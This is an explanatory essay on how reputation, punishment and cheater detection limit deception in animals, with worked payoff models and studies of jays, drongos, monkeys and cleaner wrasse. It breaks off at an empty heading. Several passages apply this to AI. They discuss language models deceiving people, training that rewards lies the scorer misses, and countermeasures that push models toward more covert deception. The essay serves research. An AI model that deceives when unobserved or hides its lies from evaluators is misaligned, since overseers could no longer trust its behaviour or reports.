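# Reputation, punishment and cheater detection as evolved checks on deception

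## How deception can pay, and five things that limit it

Animals and people often gain by misleading one another. Some edible butterflies have the wing patterns of poisonous species. Red deer stags pull the larynx down as they roar, which makes them sound bigger than they are. Footballers fall over untouched to win free kicks. Such deception is studied mainly in evolutionary biology, with help from game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) and, more recently, artificial intelligence research.

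The field's central puzzle is why receivers still respond to signals when senders can gain by lying. If every sender lied whenever a lie would help, receivers would learn nothing from the signals and would do better to ignore them. Senders would then gain nothing by signalling. *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls*, a study of wild capuchin monkeys, describes this collapse as the expected outcome for a highly unreliable signal. Yet birds still fly from alarm calls, and people still ask strangers for directions. Deception also depends on signals being reliable enough for receivers to heed them, as Pisanski and Reby (2021) point out in *Efficacy in deceptive vocal exaggeration of human body size*.

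A signal can be false most of the time and still be worth responding to. Suppose a bird uses 1 unit of energy by fleeing, but loses 100 if it stays put when a hawk is coming. The bird then gains by fleeing as long as more than one alarm in a hundred is true. So it makes sense to define an honest signal as one that is accurate often enough for receivers to gain by responding to it. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, use "reliable on average" in this sense, and expect signals at evolutionary equilibrium to meet the standard. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026), in *A general signalling theory*, object that signals can persist without being honest even on average. Some of that disagreement is probably about words, since an alarm that is false 95 times in 100 would still meet Searcy and Nowicki's standard in the hawk example.

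### What counts as deception

Philosophers have traditionally held that a deceiver must intend to cause a false belief. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, note that this rules out fireflies and butterflies, which evolved to mislead without intending to. Biologists mostly define deception by its effect, as behaviour that leads another to a false belief or a mistaken response, to the deceiver's advantage. The definition includes mistaken responses because many victims may have no real beliefs.

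In the 1980s, Robert Mitchell sorted deception into four levels, partly by intent. *Catch me if you can*, a study of free-living mice, gives examples. The beetle daisy is at the lowest level. Its spots resemble female bee flies, and male flies pollinate the flower when they try to mate with the spots. The second level covers fixed responses to a particular stimulus, such as a mouse freezing when it smells a predator. The third covers deceptive acts that an animal has learned because they brought a reward, without intending to deceive. Only the fourth requires an intention to deceive. The third level is probably the closest to what training can produce in an AI system.

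The primate researchers Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten introduced a narrower term, tactical deception, for cases where an animal uses an ordinary behaviour in an unusual context, so that another animal misreads it. An example would be a monkey that gives the alarm call when there is no predator and eats while its rivals run.

AI research has largely adopted the definition of deception by its effect. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, call a signal deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and thereby gives the sender an actual or potential gain. This definition mentions the sender's belief, which is a little odd because it is meant to avoid questions about the sender's mind. They distinguish deception from hallucination, in which a model produces false or nonsensical text but gains nothing from the reader's response.

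This behavioural definition of deception doesn't specify the cause. A language model, a program that learns from a large body of text to produce more text, may repeat a misconception because it was common in that text. Another model may produce the same false sentence because of the effect the sentence will have on the reader. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) accepts the behavioural definition for classifying risks but finds it too coarse to explain why a model chose the behaviour. That seems right, and the cause matters for remedies, since better data might correct the first model but do little for the second.

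### Refusing help and lying about it

Much of the theory concerns cooperation rather than truth-telling. The usual model is the donation game. *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* (LaPorte, Hilbe and Nowak, 2023) analyses a version in which two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. A player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b, where b is larger than c. A player who defects loses nothing and gives nothing. Each player therefore gets b − c if both cooperate and zero if both defect. In a single round, a player does better by c from defecting, whatever the other does.

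Repetition can change this. Let w be the chance, after each round, that the same two players meet again, so that they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. Suppose one of them plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. A partner who does the same earns (b − c)/(1 − w) over the whole relationship. A partner who always defects takes b in the first round and nothing after it. Cooperation is worth more when

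(b − c)/(1 − w) > b, which simplifies to w > c/b.

With b = 3 and c = 1, the chance of meeting again, w, has to exceed one third. At w = 0.5, the pair play two rounds on average, and the cooperator earns 4 while the defector earns 3. At w = 0.2, they play only 1.25 rounds on average, and the cooperator earns 2.5 while the defector still earns 3. The condition shows only that reciprocal help can persist once it is established. In a population where everybody defects, a single tit-for-tat player loses c to each new partner and gets nothing back.

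Nobody lies in this game, because players send no messages and defectors refuse help openly. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, call such a player an honest defector. They contrast it with a tactical deceiver, who hides the refusal, for instance by waiting until nobody is looking or by lying about past conduct. Both cheat, in the sense that they take the benefit of an exchange without giving help in return, but only the deceiver gets around tit-for-tat, which depends on knowing what the partner did last time. People can also lie without cheating in this sense, since a colleague may do a full share of the work and still lie about having a degree. An experiment that counts acts of help therefore measures cooperation but doesn't show whether anyone was truthful.

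### When a lie pays

A sender will refrain from deceiving as long as the potential cost is greater than the potential benefit. *Receivers Limit the Prevalence of Deception in Humans*, a study of diving in soccer, puts the principle in roughly those words, and a few symbols make it usable. Let telling the truth pay H. Let a lie pay G if it goes undetected and cost S if somebody detects it, and let p be the detection probability. The lie is worth (1 − p)G − pS on average, so lying pays only while

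(1 − p)G − pS > H, that is, while p < (G − H)/(G + S).

If G = 10, H = 4 and S = 5, the threshold for p is 6/15, or 0.4. If receivers catch three lies in ten, a lie brings in 5.5 on average, more than the 4 from telling the truth. If they catch half, it brings in only 2.5. Raising the penalty from 5 to 20 halves the threshold to 0.2, but no penalty works if p is zero. Raising the reward for truth from 4 to 7 also lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.2.

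These quantities are less solid than they look in the algebra. The penalty, for example, depends on who minds the lie. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001), in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*, imagine a dealer selling a car that does 20 miles to the gallon. A buyer who was told 30 and later finds out will be angry, and may sue or ruin the dealer's name, but one who was told 10 will hardly complain, though that claim was just as false. Such sanctions discourage harmful lies but not harmless or flattering ones.

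Receivers also punish honest senders by mistake sometimes, and Lachmann and colleagues show that this lowers the payoff from honest signalling. In the example above, suppose receivers wrongly treat one honest sender in ten as a liar. The average payoff from honesty then falls from 4 to 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 5 = 3.1, and receivers have to catch 46 per cent of lies, up from 40, before honesty is the better choice. Heavier penalties increase the honest sender's loss from each such error.

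p has to be the chance of detecting a lie in time to change what the receiver does, or at least in time to punish, because a lie recognised too late has already benefited the liar. Pisanski and Reby had 40 men and women speak vowels naturally and while trying to sound larger or smaller, and asked 97 listeners to judge their heights. When speakers exaggerated their size, listeners overestimated the men's heights by 3.4 centimetres on average and the women's by 1.9. Asked afterwards whether each voice was natural, exaggerated or reduced, the same listeners were right 51 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. But their height estimates had been least accurate for the voices they later identified as deceptive. When a new group of 98 listeners judged deception first and height straight after, the bias fell by about half.

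The biggest problem is that p can change. If receivers catch half of all lies, honesty is the better strategy in the example, but a liar who finds a way to be caught only 30 per cent of the time does better by lying. Liars who are easy to catch do badly and become rare, which leaves the ones who are hard to catch. Receivers may also adapt, and McNally and Jackson consider the possibility that they get better at spotting deceivers as deceivers become common. A value of p measured today is therefore a poor guide to its value after many rounds of adaptation on both sides.

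### The five checks

Each check on deception that biologists and economists discuss changes one or more of these quantities. Repeated interaction mainly raises the penalty, because a liar who is caught loses future business. If the chance of another meeting is always 0.9, an honest sender can expect nine more meetings worth 4 each. If the partner never again trusts a proven liar, losing those meetings raises the penalty by 36, from 5 to 41, and the threshold for p drops from 0.4 to about 0.12.

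Reputation extends that loss to partners the liar has never met. An individual's reputation is what others believe about its past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who are known to have helped others. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* explains that this does not require the same two individuals to meet twice. But people need information about how others have behaved, and much of it comes from gossip, which may be false.

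Punishment, whether by the victim or a third party, adds to S directly. Cheater detection, the ability to recognise that someone has taken a benefit without meeting its condition, raises p. The other checks depend heavily on it, since a partner can hardly drop, denounce or punish a cheat whom nobody has noticed. Costly signalling, a family of theories on which signals stay honest because of what they cost, or would cost a dishonest sender, is the partial exception, because a false signal that is costly to produce costs the sender something even if everyone believes it.

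### Selection and in-context adaptation

Most of the theory is about selection rather than a sender who calculates what pays. Selection is any process that makes better-scoring behaviour more common. In natural selection, the score is the number of surviving offspring, and behaviour spreads by inheritance. In imitation, individuals copy whoever is doing well. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulates imitation among agents that fight over resources. When an agent runs out of resources, a new agent replaces it and copies the signalling strategy, honest or deceptive, of the richer of two agents drawn at random from the same class.

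Reinforcement learning is a form of selection inside a single program. The program tries actions and receives a numerical reward for each, and an algorithm adjusts its weights, the stored numbers that determine how it responds, to make well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward depends on what the scorer notices, so training makes lying less likely when the scorer catches the lie and more likely when the lie passes for the truth and earns G. The same training can make a program more honest or better at hiding its lies, depending on how often lies fool the scorer and which behaviour is easier to learn.

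A language model can also change its behaviour without any change to its weights. Suppose a language-model agent, which chooses actions and sends messages in pursuit of a goal, is bargaining with others, and its prompt (the text it receives before acting) includes a warning that the others will publish the name of anyone who lies. The agent may well report its position accurately. This is in-context adaptation. The change comes from the prompt or memory, so the old behaviour can return if someone deletes the warning. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, changes the weights, and those changes remain after the warning is deleted.

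A test on a fixed model can show how that model responds to reputation or fines, but not what kind of model a thousand rounds of training under the same rules would produce, just as an afternoon's experiment with students cannot show what their descendants would be like. The line between fixed models and selection is not perfectly sharp, because a company that keeps whichever agents or prompts earn the most is selecting among them even without further training.

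Chen and colleagues argue that countermeasures against AI deception act as selection pressures, pushing models towards more covert forms of it. Whether this happens probably depends on how often detection succeeds, what rewards honesty brings, and whether concealment is easier to learn than honesty. The practical question is which of the five checks would select for honest agents rather than better deceivers when built into the environments where AI agents interact and learn.

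## Siberian jays: heeding only the warnings of former group members

False alarm calls are especially hard for receivers to stop, because ignoring a true alarm can be fatal, while fleeing from a false one means only a missed meal.

Let F be the cost of fleeing, mostly lost feeding time, which the bird pays whether or not a predator is there. Let D be the average loss from staying put when the alarm is true: the chance that the predator catches the bird, multiplied by what the bird then loses. If a share q of alarms is true, ignoring an alarm costs qD on average, so fleeing is the better choice while

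qD > F, that is, while q > F/D.

In the earlier hawk example, with F at 1 and D at 100, this threshold was one true alarm in a hundred, so callers could lie often and still be heeded. A receiver that knew which callers to believe could avoid fleeing from many false alarms.

Cunha and Griesser (2021), in *Who do you trust?*, tested whether Siberian jays in northern Sweden know whose warnings to trust. The jays live in groups of a breeding pair and up to five other birds, not all of them relatives. Each group defends a territory and hides food throughout it in autumn, then lives on these stores through a winter that lasts from October to early May. Hawks are the main cause of death. A jay that sees a perched hawk gives a warning call used only for perched hawks, then approaches and mobs it. Neighbours who intrude on a territory sometimes give the same call when there is no hawk, which can get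 them access to the food. Group members have less reason to deceive each other, since they all depend on the same territory.

Researchers observed false calls about every fifth day but a perched hawk only about once every 8.5 months, or roughly 52 false calls for each hawk. If a jay loses 1 each time it flees (F) and 100 when it ignores a true warning (D), then over those 8.5 months a jay that flees from every call loses 53, one that ignores every call loses 100, and one that flees only from the true warning loses 1. A jay that cannot tell callers apart should therefore flee every time, even though 52 of its 53 flights are unnecessary.

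Cunha and Griesser correctly argue from the same two rates that a neighbour's call is very unlikely to mean a hawk. Whether a jay should ignore the call also depends on D and F, however. At these rates, a jay benefits from ignoring everybody only if D is less than 53 times F, and they did not measure D or F.

### The playback experiments

Cunha and Griesser placed a stuffed sparrowhawk near a feeder and recorded the warning calls of 20 male and 20 female breeders, each feeding alone. They then waited until another breeder was alone at a feeder stocked with pig fat, and played it 93 seconds of these calls from a loudspeaker three or four metres away.

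The first experiment, in autumn 2014, used 12 breeders, in six pairs whose members had lived in the same group two to five years earlier and now bred on separate territories. Each bird heard calls from its former companion and from a stranger whose group lived at least 6 kilometres away, with at least two days between the playbacks. The second experiment, a year later, used 28 pairs of breeders that held adjacent territories but had never shared a group, and compared responses to a neighbour's calls and a stranger's. In 2017 Cunha and Griesser also timed breeders at the feeder without playing any calls.

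| Caller | Average time before leaving | Average time before returning |
|---|---|---|
| Former group member (first experiment) | 0.3 seconds | 437 seconds |
| Stranger (first experiment) | 9.2 seconds | 184 seconds |
| Neighbour (second experiment) | 20.1 seconds | 193 seconds |
| Stranger (second experiment) | 15.2 seconds | 132 seconds |
| No call | 45.1 seconds | 68 seconds |

When breeders heard a former group member, they left almost instantly and stayed away for more than seven minutes. They took much longer to leave when they heard a stranger, and came back sooner. Their responses to neighbours and strangers did not differ significantly.

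Breeders who heard warning calls from neighbours or strangers left significantly earlier than breeders who heard nothing, although they did not stay away significantly longer. Cunha and Griesser's description of the breeders as ignoring these calls is therefore a little too strong, since they seem to have discounted the warnings heavily without dismissing them.

### What the trust is based on

Familiarity alone cannot explain these results. Jays meet their neighbours about once a day, yet they responded no more strongly to neighbours' warnings than to strangers', and they responded at once to former group members they had not lived with for years. Bad experiences with particular callers cannot explain the results either, because a jay that distrusted only birds that had fooled it would have fled when it heard a stranger's warning. Cunha and Griesser conclude that jays trust only the warnings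 of past cooperation partners.

A weaker version of the familiarity explanation is still possible. Group members interact almost constantly, while neighbours meet only briefly, so listeners had once known a former group member far better than any neighbour. Jays that live closely together also cooperate, and the experiments could not separate the effects of familiarity and cooperation. Neither kinship nor how long two birds had lived together predicted how a listener responded to a former group member, but a sample of 12 birds would probably have revealed only a large effect.

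The experiments also leave open how a jay recognises a trustworthy caller. It may remember individual voices, sort callers into broad classes, or heed calls that sound like its own. The calls of former group members were more alike than those of neighbours or strangers. But the male and female of a breeding pair usually grew up on different territories and so probably call differently, which would make it hard for a group to develop a call of its own. An outsider might learn to imitate a call, so deception would be easier if jays rely on how a call sounds than if they rely on having lived with the caller.

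Past cooperation is only an indirect sign of honesty. It is reliable on average because neighbours give more false warnings than group members do. But a former companion that now breeds elsewhere no longer depends on the listener's territory, and could presumably gain as much from a false alarm there as any other intruder. The recordings of former companions were also false alarms, and listeners lost the most feeding time to them. Cunha and Griesser did not test whether listeners stop trusting a caller after several false warnings.

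An earlier playback experiment may explain why neighbours still give false warnings even though breeders discount them so heavily. When breeders were feeding with juveniles, all of them left immediately on hearing a stranger's warning. Cunha and Griesser suggest that juveniles have to learn what the call means by watching older birds respond to it, so the older birds respond whoever is calling, which an intruder can exploit.

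### Losing trust through experience

Vervet monkeys learn to ignore a caller that has given false alarms. Cheney and Seyfarth (1996), in *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, describe experiments they published in 1988. They repeatedly played a vervet another monkey's leopard alarm when there was no leopard nearby, and she soon stopped responding. When they then played the same caller's eagle alarm, she reacted as strongly as if a monkey had seen an eagle.

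A vervet's distrust of one caller's call could spread to that caller's other calls if they had a similar meaning. Female vervets often give a long trill, the wrr, when another group encroaches on their range, and a different-sounding chutter when the encounter turns aggressive. A monkey that had stopped responding to one caller's wrrs also responded weakly to that caller's chutters. *Decrease in alarm call response among tufted capuchins in competitive feeding contexts* (Wheeler, 2010) counts the vervet work among several studies in which receivers ignored unreliable individuals more often.

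Vervets seem to discount a caller only on the subject where it has proved unreliable. This makes sense if the caller made an honest mistake, since a monkey that is poor at spotting leopards may be good at spotting eagles. It is a weaker defence against a liar, which can switch to false calls about something else.

A bird that learns from experience is also fooled several times first. In *The association between evidence of a predator threat and responsiveness*, a playback study of Western Australian magpies, the birds initially responded alike to alarms played with and without a predator stimulus. By the eighth call, they spent less time on the lookout after alarms without the stimulus. A jay that distrusts outsiders from the start avoids most of those wasted responses, but it may react too slowly when an outsider has really seen a hawk.

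### Drongos that change their calls

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird of southern Africa, can get around this kind of learning. In *Flexible alarm mimicry in drongos*, Flower (2014) studied 64 individually recognisable drongos in the Kalahari Desert. They spend over a quarter of their time following other animals, including meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and they give true alarms when they see a predator approach. When one of these animals finds a large piece of food, a drongo may give a false alarm and take what the animal drops as it runs for cover. Such thefts supply 23 per cent of the drongos' food by weight.

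False drongo alarms sometimes fool babblers, but babblers cannot simply stop listening. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* points out that they defend themselves better against predators by responding to drongo alarms. Animals with a drongo on watch also spend less time on the lookout and find more food.

Each drongo has between 9 and 32 different alarm calls. Researchers have recorded 51 types in false alarms, 45 of which imitate the alarms of other species. Flower tested whether this variety is useful by playing calls to 22 babblers that were handling food. Each babbler heard sets of three alarms, 20 minutes apart. When all three were of the same type, the babblers' responses became shorter. When the third switched from a drongo's own alarm to an imitation of a starling's, or vice versa, they responded for as long as before.

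Wild drongos make the same switch. Flower observed 151 repeat attempts to rob the same target, and the drongo changed its call in 74 per cent of them. Drongos were more likely to change their call after a failed attempt, and after a failure they stole food more often if they changed it than if they repeated it. Both findings only just reached statistical significance, and the comparison of success rates is based on 60 attempts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

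A drongo could switch calls without understanding what babblers think. It would behave the same way if it had only learned to try something else when a call failed, and that would put it at the third of Mitchell's levels, deception learned through reward.

Babblers are vulnerable to drongos' deception because they get used to particular calls rather than particular drongos. Flower suggests that a species that could recognise individual drongos could track each one's record across all its calls, and that selection might then favour drongos that disguise their identity. Even without that ability, babblers might eventually get used to every call a drongo has. The jays' rule would not suit babblers very well, because the drongo that robs them also warns them.

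### Capuchins and snub-nosed monkeys

Researchers have looked in two other kinds of monkey for counter-deception, meaning behaviour that makes another animal's deception less successful. The evidence is ambiguous for capuchins and weaker still for golden snub-nosed monkeys.

Tufted capuchins in Argentina's Iguazú National Park give a "hiccup" call in response to cats and snakes. Low-ranking capuchins also give it when no predator is present but there is food that dominant monkeys would otherwise keep to themselves. According to The Scientist's *Can monkeys mislead*, 12 of the 14 monkeys seen doing this were within two metres of a feeding platform, and the calls made at least one nearby monkey flee 40 per cent of the time.

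Wheeler compared how capuchins responded to hiccup alarm calls with no visible cause in two settings. Away from contested food, the observed monkey fled after 12 of 44 alarms, or 27 per cent. Around platforms baited with banana, it fled after 8 of 105, or just under 8 per cent. It looked around without fleeing about equally often in both settings, after 25 and 22 per cent of alarms. Looking around takes little effort and doesn't leave the food unguarded.

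This could be distrust, but the condition q > F/D allows another explanation. A monkey may flee less because it considers alarms near food less reliable, which lowers q, or because it gives up more by leaving a pile of banana than by leaving an ordinary patch of forest, which raises F. Only the first would be a response to deception. The monkeys may also just be less attentive to calls of any kind while competing for food.

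Distrust alone doesn't explain some of the details. Monkeys more than two metres from a platform fled after only 2 of 54 alarms, compared with 4 of 17 for monkeys right beside a platform. Wheeler had expected the more distant monkeys to flee most readily, since they had the least food to lose. He suggests that their distance from the caller may explain the result. False alarms tend to come from beside the platforms, so a monkey further away would be in less danger if the predator were real.

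*Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* reports a later experiment in which capuchins heard 12 false alarms and 12 alarms that other capuchins had given to predators, mostly models, all away from contested food. The monkeys reacted to 11 of the false alarms and 10 of the others, so they probably weren't detecting false alarms by sound. They also heeded callers known to give false alarms, so whether they respond seems to depend on the setting. A useful further test would be to play capuchins their separate alarm for birds of prey, which they don't appear to use deceptively, while they compete for food. If they ignored that alarm too, distraction or the risk of losing food by leaving would be a better explanation than distrust.

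For *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* (2023), Wang, Kong and colleagues filmed 200 feeding sessions of a free-ranging band in China. They analysed 7,772 alarm calls, of which only 221 followed a potential threat. They classed 3,915 as deceptive because they could find no threat, fight or earlier alarm that had prompted them. These calls were more common in winter, in bad weather and at the start of a feeding session, when competition for food was probably strongest.

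If the monkeys were guarding against deception, they should have responded less to the callers most likely to be lying and when competition was strong. Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between callers, and the monkeys responded more often in winter, in bad weather and early in a session. They were more likely to flee when more time had passed since the previous unprompted alarm, which might reflect habituation. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the call may be a general alert or a sign of distress in a tense crowd. In that case, many of the 3,915 calls were not deceptive, and the monkeys had little reason to guard against them.

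## Cleaner wrasse: serving well when watched

A monkey that doubts an alarm call can do little more than stay where it is, but the fish that visit a cleaner wrasse can leave a cleaner that cheats, chase it, or avoid one they have seen cheat another fish.

The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, *Labroides dimidiatus*, is a coral-reef fish about as long as a finger. Adults hold small territories called cleaning stations, where other fish, their clients, come to have parasites removed from their skin. A cleaner has more than 2,000 of these encounters a day. However, it would rather eat the client's mucus than parasites. As Binning, Rey and colleagues (2017) explain in *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse*, mucus protects the client from scrapes, ultraviolet light and infection, and gives the cleaner extra calories and essential amino acids.

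A cleaner that eats mucus is cheating, since it feeds on the client without doing the job the client came for, but it isn't lying, because the client feels the bite. The client's body jolts when bitten, so researchers can count jolts to measure how often cleaners cheat. By then the cleaner has swallowed the mucus, and the client can only respond by leaving the cleaner worse off than if it hadn't bitten. Most clients can't do this through tit-for-tat, because they have no way to cheat the cleaner back. The exceptions are a few predators that could eat the cleaner, and cleaners treat them very well.

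### Leaving and chasing

Clients with access to several stations swim off after a bite and try a different cleaner next time. Residents, which can reach only one station, chase the cleaner instead. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) tested whether either response changes a cleaner's behaviour. They replaced the client with a Plexiglas plate on a lever. The plate carried seven pieces of prawn to represent mucus and seven pieces of a less attractive mixture containing fish flakes to represent parasites. When 24 wild-caught cleaners could eat freely, 91 per cent of the first seven items they took were prawn.

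The cleaners then had six training sessions in three groups of eight. When a fish ate prawn, the plate left in one group, chased the fish for a second or two in another, and did nothing in the third. In a final test, none of the plates reacted. The fish whose plate had done nothing in training ended with a 100 per cent preference for prawn, while both other groups ate significantly less prawn than they had at the start.

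The trained fish could not know that the final plate was harmless until they tried the prawn. The test therefore shows what they had learned to expect, not how long they would have held back after finding that eating prawn had no consequences. The chasing plate was also removed for two hours after the second piece of prawn, so this experiment cannot separate the effects of chasing and losing the meal.

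### Losing patience during a single visit

A client's ability to leave can restrain a cleaner even if the two fish never meet again. A cleaner makes many decisions in one meeting, unlike a player in the donation game, and the client can end the visit after any of them.

Pessina, Johnstone and colleagues (2026), in *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, model such a visit. The client arrives with a need for cleaning, k, between 0 and 1, which the cleaner doesn't know. By time t, staying is worth only k − t to the client, because it has fewer parasites left to lose. If the cleaner exploits it at rate x, the client stays only while

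k − t > x.

A cleaner that takes more mucus gains more at each moment but drives away more clients. The model is easy to solve by hand if clients' needs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of clients still willing to stay at time t is then 1 − t − x, so the cleaner's average take is x(1 − t − x), which is largest when

x = (1 − t)/2.

Exploitation should therefore start at 0.5 and fall to 0.25 by t = 0.5. A cleaner does best to cheat early, while the client still has a lot to gain by staying. Pessina and colleagues found the same decline for other distributions of need, although under one of them cheating rises again in very long visits, which would almost never happen.

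They then filmed cleaners on a reef in French Polynesia and analysed visits in which the client jolted at least twice. In 61 visits to bluestreak cleaners, the time between the first and second jolts was about 38 per cent longer than the time from the start to the first jolt. In 23 visits to a related cleaner, *Labroides bicolor*, it was about 89 per cent longer. The analysis excluded clients that left after one bite, which were probably the least tolerant.

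In the laboratory, 12 cleaners of each species fed from plates with 15 flakes and three pieces of prawn, and the plate was removed half the time when they ate prawn. Both species ate more flakes between the first and second pieces of prawn than before the first. Depletion may explain part of that increase, since a fish that prefers prawn but picks partly at random will take longer to reach the next piece when only two are left. But depletion on a plate cannot explain the pattern on the reef.

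*L. bicolor* is a useful comparison with the bluestreak cleaner because it roams over a large area, and its clients can't easily seek it out or avoid it. Both species cheated less as a visit went on, whereas people playing repeated games with a known end tend to cooperate less as the end approaches. The likelihood of meeting a client again still seems to affect how much cleaners cheat overall. Bluestreak cleaners cheat less often than *L. bicolor*, and *L. bicolor* exploits clients less in the core of its range, where it is more likely to meet them again soon.

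### What bystanders see

A client that arrives while the cleaner is busy can watch how it treats the fish ahead. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter report that clients on the reef almost always invite a cleaner to inspect them if they have just seen it finish peacefully with another client. They do so less often if they saw nothing, and least often if the last visit ended in conflict.

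In an aquarium experiment, Bshary and Grutter let a client fish see two cleaners through one-way mirrors. Each cleaner had a model fish, and one of the models was smeared with prawn. The cleaner with that model spent an average of 250 seconds of the ten-minute trial feeding from it, while the other spent 20 seconds with its model. They tested 14 clients in each of two years, and both times the clients spent significantly more than half their time near the busier cleaner.

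A second experiment tested whether cleaners could learn to behave well to keep a bystander from leaving. Each of 24 cleaners fed from two plates presented together, each holding two flakes and two pieces of prawn. For 12 of the cleaners, both plates were removed when the cleaner ate prawn from one, as if a waiting client had seen the bite and left. A cleaner in this group got three items if it ate both flakes and one piece of prawn from the first plate. If it ate only the two flakes and moved on, it could eat three more items from the second plate, for a total of five. For the other 12, eating prawn from a plate removed only that plate, so they had no reason to hold back on the first.

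The cleaners with linked plates ate a larger share of flakes from the first plate than the others. But the typical cleaner in this group still avoided eating the prawn on the first plate in only 7 of 20 rounds, compared with 1.5 in the other group.

Pinto (2015), in *Adjustments of levels of cooperation in cleaner wrasse Labroides dimidiatus*, objects that many species might be able to learn this as a feeding puzzle, and doubts that clients on the reef judge cleaners by how long they work, since clients often don't wait long enough to see. Pinto and colleagues therefore tested real cleaners with real clients, some of them carrying parasites. Among the ten cleaners with parasitised clients, bystanders spent less time near those that had worked for longer, the opposite of the earlier result. Longer visits included more jolts, and bystanders spent less time near cleaners whose clients had jolted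 more (correlation −0.74). The number of jolts per minute had no significant effect.

If bystanders count jolts without allowing for the length of the visit, they treat a cleaner that works for a long time and bites occasionally as worse than one that hardly works at all. Ten cases are too few to be sure that bystanders ignore visit length, because the number of jolts and the length of the visit were closely correlated.

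Pinto's team also found that cleaners immediately treated their current client better when a bystander came into view. Biologists call such changes audience effects. In further experiments, cleaners gave better service when the bystander was more valuable relative to the current client.

A cleaner's reputation may last only a few seconds. Bshary and Grutter point out that clients don't need to remember anything, because they react immediately to what they see. This makes the system easy for fish to use, but it also means a cleaner needs to behave well only while another fish is watching. A bystander that sees good service may get worse service itself if no other fish is waiting.

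### Learning from other cleaners' mistakes

Cleaners can also learn from clients' reactions to other cleaners. Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020), in *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, let ten juveniles watch an adult feed from a plate that moved away when the adult ate prawn. Ten others saw the plate move away after a similar time, but the adult could not reach it. All 20 then fed from plates that moved away when they ate prawn. Over 15 tests, those that had watched an adult feed ate against their preference for prawn significantly more than the others did.

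By watching adults, juvenile cleaners can also learn which clients they can bite safely. In another experiment, 19 juveniles watched an adult feed from two plates, one that tolerated prawn-eating and one that responded by fleeing or giving chase. Afterwards they preferred the tolerant plate, whereas without the demonstration they chose at random. A client that responds to cheating may therefore protect itself partly by sending cleaners to more tolerant fish.

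Truskanov and colleagues conclude that the juveniles learned from the consequences of the adults' behaviour rather than just copying it. When adults had learned to prefer one colour of plate for no useful reason, juveniles that watched them did not pick up the preference.

### Males that punish their partners

Cleaners sometimes work in male–female pairs. If one bites, the client may leave and both lose a meal, though only the biter gets any mucus. Even so, *Pairs of cooperating cleaner fish provide better service quality than singletons* (2008) found that clients get better service from a pair. Researchers attribute this mainly to the females, which are smaller than the males and get chased when they drive a client away.

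Raihani, Grutter and Bshary, in *Punishers Benefit From Third-Party Punishment in Fish*, gave eight pairs a shared plate that was removed as soon as either fish ate prawn and returned a minute later. After a male had chased his partner, she was less likely to cheat by eating prawn the second time, and he got more food. When a partition prevented him from chasing her, she was just as likely to cheat again and he gained nothing. Because the plate was removed in both conditions, the experiment separates the effect of chasing from that of losing the meal.

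The title calls this third-party punishment because the client is the one that gets bitten. But the male is hardly a disinterested third party, since he loses his meal too. Suppose a chase costs him e in effort, and a client that stays is worth m to him. If the chase makes the female less likely, by d, to drive away each of their next n shared clients, it pays him whenever

n × d × m > e.

With n = 5, d = 0.2 and m = 1, the male benefits from a chase if he loses less by it than he gains from one client. He doesn't need to care about the client, and natural selection can favour chasing even if it doesn't benefit the wider group. Chasing fits the definition in *Punishment*, a review by Raihani and Bshary, in which the punisher accepts a temporary loss and recovers it when the offender later cooperates. Human punishment is harder to explain when the punisher has lost nothing and will never meet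 the offender again.

The deterrent wears off quickly. Raihani, Grutter and Bshary found in *Female cleaner fish cooperate more with unfamiliar males* (2012) that females were less likely to cheat again a minute after a more intense chase, but saw no significant effect after 30 to 60 minutes. Chasing could still be worthwhile because more than 2,000 encounters in a 12-hour day is nearly three a minute, so a few minutes of better behaviour could cover several clients, though the pair won't share all of them.

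The same experiments tested 24 females with two males in turn, their usual partner and an unfamiliar male of similar size. With the unfamiliar male, females ate more flakes for each piece of prawn, the equivalent of serving clients better. He also chased them more. Males may go easier on their usual partners because harming a mate also harms their own chances of breeding.

### When the male cannot see

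If fear of being chased makes a female hold back, she should cheat more when the male can't see her. McAuliffe, Drayton and colleagues (2021), in *Cleaner fish are sensitive to what their partners can and cannot see*, tested this with 12 pairs. Each female fed alone from a plate with 12 flakes and two pieces of prawn, while her partner waited behind a clear or an opaque partition. When she cheated by eating prawn, the experimenters removed the plate and released the male. Females ate an average of 4.5 flakes before the first piece of prawn when the partition was clear, and 3.6 when it was opaque. The difference tended to be bigger for females with more punitive partners.

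The opaque partition also hid the male from the female, so she may have been reacting to his absence rather than to what he could see. A second experiment tested this by letting females choose between a plate behind a clear barrier and one behind an opaque barrier. In the first 12 trials, females were more likely to choose the opaque barrier when the male was visible, as expected if they were hiding. In the next 12, the pattern reversed. Males had been more likely to punish females that fed behind the opaque barrier, whether or not the males could see them, which may be why some females changed their choice.

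Males in the first experiment also punished early cheating that they couldn't see, so the females' attempts to hide it didn't work very well. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that females may behave differently after cheating and give themselves away. Timing could be a simpler explanation. The experimenters released the male once the female ate prawn, so an early release meant that she had cheated early.

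### Good service as bait

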